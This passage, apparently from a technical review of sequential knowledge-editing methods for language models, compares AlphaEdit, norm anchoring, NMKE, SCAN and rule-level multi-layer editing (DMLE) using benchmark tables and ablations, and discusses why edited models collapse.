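| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none in 20,877 | 17,000 | none in 20,877 |

MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch, so lack of room in the matrix can't explain the collapse, at least in that model. The collapse also affects general language tasks such as judging sentiment or grammar, where all four unanchored editors brought Llama 3's scores close to zero, typically within 4,000 edits.

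### Controlling the matrix without choosing neurons

AlphaEdit addresses the overlap between keys with its projection $P$, which shields protected keys from each change. For sequential editing, Fang and colleagues also collect the keys of all earlier edits in a matrix $K_p$ and minimise

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The three terms reward the new facts, penalise large changes and penalise changes to earlier edits. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

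$$\Delta P = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

In Llama 3, AlphaEdit withstood ten times as many edits as MEMIT. But its objective treats the new values $V_1$ as fixed, however large their norms. The penalty on $\Delta P$ makes each update smaller, but many updates can still add up.

Norm anchoring fixes the length of the values instead. Liu, Zhu and colleagues make 1,000 trial edits on the original model, compute the typical length $\tau$ of the new values, and rescale every later value $\hat v_n$ to that length before writing it:

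$$v_n^{new} = \tau\,\frac{\hat v_n}{\lVert \hat v_n\rVert}$$

The direction, which determines the new answer, stays the same. If the matrix grows, the old values become longer than $\tau$, and the next edit shrinks the matrix again. The norm now has an upper limit under the same measured relationships that predicted exponential growth.

The collapse table compares the two remedies, anchoring and AlphaEdit, using editors that don't select neurons. Llama 3 collapsed after 400 edits with MEMIT alone and after 1,500 with anchoring added. AlphaEdit reached 4,000 edits alone, and with anchoring it got through the entire dataset without collapse.

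The next table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity after the full CounterFact stream (20,877 edits) and the full zsRE stream (19,086 edits).

| Model | Dataset | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CounterFact | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | zsRE | 22.3 / 20.3 / 1.6 | 93.2 / 88.3 / 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CounterFact | 84.6 / 58.4 / 69.0 | 90.4 / 55.1 / 73.2 |
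| Qwen2.5 7B | zsRE | 97.3 / 86.2 / 40.2 | 96.8 / 88.1 / 42.5 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 62.7 / 54.6 / 54.7 | 98.7 / 90.7 / 60.8 |
| GPT-J | zsRE | 86.1 / 79.4 / 21.8 | 92.1 / 85.0 / 22.2 |

The improvement is large in Llama 3 and small in Qwen2.5, where AlphaEdit already held up fairly well. In Llama 3, the anchored editor also kept most general language scores stable throughout, although paraphrase recognition declined. After a longer stream of 32,541 real changes from Wikidata, a model edited this way still gave the new answer 80% of the time.

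On single edits to fresh copies of Llama 3, anchoring slightly raised AlphaEdit's overall score, from 88.0 to 89.4, which suggests that it doesn't protect the model simply by making every edit weaker. Varying the anchor length between 4.6 and 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

Even with anchoring, Llama 3's specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.8 before editing to 60.4 at the end of the stream, so a model that hasn't collapsed can still have lost many facts about similar subjects. One would expect this if anchoring stops the matrix from growing but the keys still overlap.

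Standard specificity tests may understate such damage, since they check only a fixed list of prompts. *Beyond Local Edits* introduces a test that adds random noise to a prompt's token vectors and compares the model's final internal state before and after editing. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored clearly higher than MEMIT on standard specificity (77.2 against 70.1). On the noisy prompts, the two edited models were about equally similar to the original (83.3 against 83.7). AlphaEdit's projection may therefore protect the neighbourhood of an edited fact less well than its specificity score suggests.

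### NMKE: masking half of a layer

*Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for targeting neurons in sequential editing. Its method, NMKE (neuron-specific masked knowledge editing), computes an update with AlphaEdit, then applies it only to selected neurons.

They score each neuron on several prompts, with a method based on Yu and Ananiadou's, and select two types of neuron. "Knowledge-general" neurons have a positive score on many of the prompts. "Knowledge-specific" neurons have a very high score on at least one. If $I_{j,i}$ is the score of neuron $i$ on prompt $j$, the two criteria are

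$$r_i^{ge} = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[I_{j,i} > 0], \qquad r_i^{sp} = \max_j I_{j,i}$$

and the mask keeps a neuron that passes either threshold:

$$m_i = \mathbb{1}\left[r_i^{ge} \ge \tau^{ge} \ \text{or}\ r_i^{sp} \ge \tau^{sp}\right]$$

The thresholds depend on entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. When a few neurons score much higher than the rest, entropy is low and the mask selects a smaller share of the layer than it does when many neurons have similar scores.

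Liu, Sun and colleagues edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the new answer on zsRE.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 98 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 62 | 32 | 17 | 2 |
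| NMKE | 93 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 92 | 86 |

General abilities followed the same pattern. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Method and number of edits | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 3,000 | 26 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| NMKE, 3,000 | 59 | 64 | 68 | 26 |
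| AlphaEdit, 5,000 | 27 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| NMKE, 5,000 | 53 | 40 | 62 | 24 |

The model edited with AlphaEdit did no better than guessing, which gives 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA. The model edited with NMKE was still usable after 5,000 edits, though it had become worse at mathematics.

On CounterFact, NMKE's advantage came with weaker generalization to rewordings. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit's new answers carried over to rewordings 80% of the time and NMKE's only 56%. NMKE did better only once AlphaEdit had begun to collapse, and by 2,000 edits NMKE's specificity had fallen to 38%. In other models, the gain on zsRE was small. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, NMKE gave the new answer 90% of the time and AlphaEdit 89%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 96% and 92%. Norm anchoring also helped Llama 3 far more than Qwen2.5, as would be expected if it and NMKE mainly fix the same problem.

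### Choosing neurons, or making smaller changes?

The mask lets an edit change far more of a layer than the term "knowledge neurons" suggests. It left about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 neurons editable in each edited Llama 3 8B layer, so a typical edit changes 42% to 51% of the layer's neurons. FiNE changes about 20 neurons in the whole model.

The masked edits also moved the weights less than AlphaEdit did. In two of the edited layers, the average distance from the original weights was 38% and 47% of the distance under AlphaEdit. Unlike AlphaEdit, NMKE selects neurons by their scores. It also changes fewer weights and makes a smaller total change. Any of these differences could explain the result.

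A mask reduces the size of an edit almost automatically. Suppose AlphaEdit's change is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $r$. For the subject's key $k$, it adds $u\,(r \cdot k)$ to the layer's output. With the mask, it adds

$$u \sum_i m_i\, r_i\, k_i$$

If the selected neurons supply 60% of the original sum, this layer makes only 60% of the intended correction, though later layers can make up some of the difference. The shortfall may be why NMKE was slightly less effective than AlphaEdit in the first 100 edits and generalized less well on CounterFact.

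The mask can also break the protection provided by AlphaEdit's projection. In the three-neuron matrix, the projected row vector was (1, 0.5, −0.5), which leaves fact B unchanged because 0.5 and −0.5 cancel for its key (0, 1, 1). If a mask removes the third entry, nothing cancels the 0.5 and the edit changes B. So it isn't obvious that masking should reduce interference, and NMKE could plausibly succeed because it makes a smaller overall change instead.

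The ablations in *Edit Less, Achieve More* help to narrow this down. One version of NMKE scaled each neuron's update by its attribution score but didn't cut any neurons off. It used the same information about which neurons matter, yet it collapsed much as AlphaEdit did:

| Version | New answer given (%) | Also in other wordings (%) | Unrelated answers intact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 62 | 54 | 14 |
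| Scaled by score, no cut-off | 72 | 61 | 19 |
| Only neurons that pass both criteria | 75 | 63 | 80 |
| Only neurons that pass exactly one | 85 | 74 | 78 |
| NMKE | 94 | 86 | 74 |

(The ablations label these results as 2,000 edits, but the figures for AlphaEdit and NMKE match the main results for 1,500.)

The sets of neurons in the third and fourth rows have no members in common, but editing either one prevented the collapse. Restricting the edits to knowledge-general neurons or to knowledge-specific neurons also worked, with success rates of roughly 90% and 80%, respectively, after 2,000 edits. The choice of neurons affects how often the edits succeed, but no particular set seems necessary for preventing collapse.

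Liu, Sun and colleagues support their selection with a different experiment, in which they silenced neurons in LLaMA2-7B. Silencing the ten highest-scoring neurons that were active across all tested subjects cut accuracy on college biology from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model produced brackets and corrupted symbols. Silencing ten neurons specific to college biology cost only about two points. They take this as evidence that knowledge is localized in a small set of neurons. But a model that can no longer write a sensible answer has lost something more basic than biology, and it is hard to see why an editor should prefer such neurons. (The editing method uses a looser definition of "general", based on prompts for one edit instead of whole subjects, so it may select different ones.)

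Changing fewer weights doesn't explain the gain on its own either. RECT keeps only the most important part of each weight change, without scoring neurons. In Llama 3, it collapsed at the same point as MEMIT, although it lasted longer in GPT-J. RECT may fail because the largest changes, which it keeps, can still make the weight matrix grow.

The evidence for limiting size is stronger, because anchoring changes only the length of the values and makes AlphaEdit last at least five times as long in Llama 3. This result shows that a model can keep working after 20,000 edits to whole matrices. Selecting neurons may still be useful, because a good selection might protect similar subjects, which anchoring doesn't do well.

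*Edit Less, Achieve More* doesn't include the obvious control, a random mask. Pan and colleagues tested random neurons for FiNE, but only in single edits. The missing experiment would run AlphaEdit twice, once on a random half of the neurons and once on all neurons with every update scaled down until the weights move as little as they do under NMKE. If the model collapsed in both runs but not under NMKE, that would be good evidence that choosing neurons helps. Adding norm anchoring to NMKE would show whether the mask still helps once the values can't grow.

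### SCAN: fine targeting outside the weights

*SCAN* goes further in its choice of targets, using the sparse features of transcoders instead of neurons, but it leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For every edit, it estimates how strongly each feature $u$ influences each later feature $v$:

$$A_{v,u} = \frac{\partial M_v}{\partial z_u}\, z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the activation of $u$, and $M_v$ measures the activation of $v$. Influence can also pass through other features, so the method adds up all paths:

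$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

SCAN discards weak connections, keeps the features that are active at the last token of the subject, and trains new output vectors for them. For each new prompt, it finds the important features and compares them with the set stored for each edit. If the overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) exceeds 0.25, it adds that edit's stored correction to the residual stream.

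After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the results were as follows:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
| MELO | 90.1 | 59.7 | 48.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

SCAN also did best overall in Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 8B, and scores on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, held up through 3,000 edits.

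We can learn little from these results about whether finer targeting protects the weights, because SCAN doesn't edit them. If no stored edit matches a prompt, the original model answers it. GRACE, which also stores edits outside the weights but doesn't select features, had even better specificity, but it almost never applies an edit when the prompt is reworded.

The choice of features clearly helps in recognising rewordings of an edit's prompt. In Qwen3 8B, using all the important features, the prompt had an average overlap of 0.26 with its rewordings and 0.30 with prompts about other subjects, so the two were impossible to tell apart. Using only features active at the subject's last token, the averages were 0.59 and 0.16. Many of the excluded features represented general ideas such as "language", which a question about anyone's mother tongue would activate. Random features were not tested,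 although they would presumably make a poor trigger.

These papers don't provide enough evidence to rank NMKE, SCAN and norm anchoring, because none compares its method with the other two. All three papers include AlphaEdit, but its scores depend heavily on the setup. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, its generalization was 76% in the NMKE experiments, where LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was edited one fact at a time, and 39.6% in the SCAN experiments, where the 3.1 version was edited in batches of 100.

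### Rules may need edits in several places

Editing can also target rules, such as the formula for the geometric mean. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote a false version of each in three forms. For example, if the geometric mean is changed to $\sqrt{a+b}$, the edited model should give that formula, describe it in words as the square root of the sum, and answer 5 for 16 and 9.

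In causal tracing on GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their strongest effect in layers 2 to 4 and worked examples in layers 13 to 15. The other three models showed a similar split. Wang and colleagues therefore built DMLE, a version of MEMIT that makes one update in early layers for formulas and descriptions and a separate one in middle layers for examples.

The table compares it with variants that edit all three forms in one fixed block of neighbouring layers. The "consistent" score measures whether the edited rule holds across the three forms, and the "applied" score measures whether the model uses the rule correctly on numbers.

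| Method | Qwen2 7B: consistent | Qwen2 7B: applied | Llama 3 8B: consistent | Llama 3 8B: applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 19.6 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| Same layers, separate updates | 82.5 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 35.5 |
| Same layers, joint update | 84.3 | 51.4 | 43.0 | 37.3 |
| Different layers, separate updates | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 40.4 |
| DMLE | 87.6 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

In Wang and colleagues' ablation, most of the improvement in consistency came from editing all three forms of a rule together, even in the same layers. The MEMIT baseline edited each form independently, so none of its edits used the whole rule. Using different layers mainly helped the model apply the rule to numbers, by about 13 points in Qwen2 and 3 to 5 in Llama 3. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that editing one layer or one block of layers can't reliably change a rule.

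Editing several layers can help with ordinary facts as well as rules. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edited CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B in successive batches. Choosing a layer with a selection algorithm worked better than always using the same one, and editing the chosen layer together with its neighbours worked best.

It is also unclear whether the layers have to match the tracing results. Wang and colleagues could test this by swapping the layers, editing worked examples in the early ones and formulas in the middle ones. If the swapped version did equally well, the benefit would come from keeping the two kinds of edit in separate matrices, where their keys can't interfere with each other.
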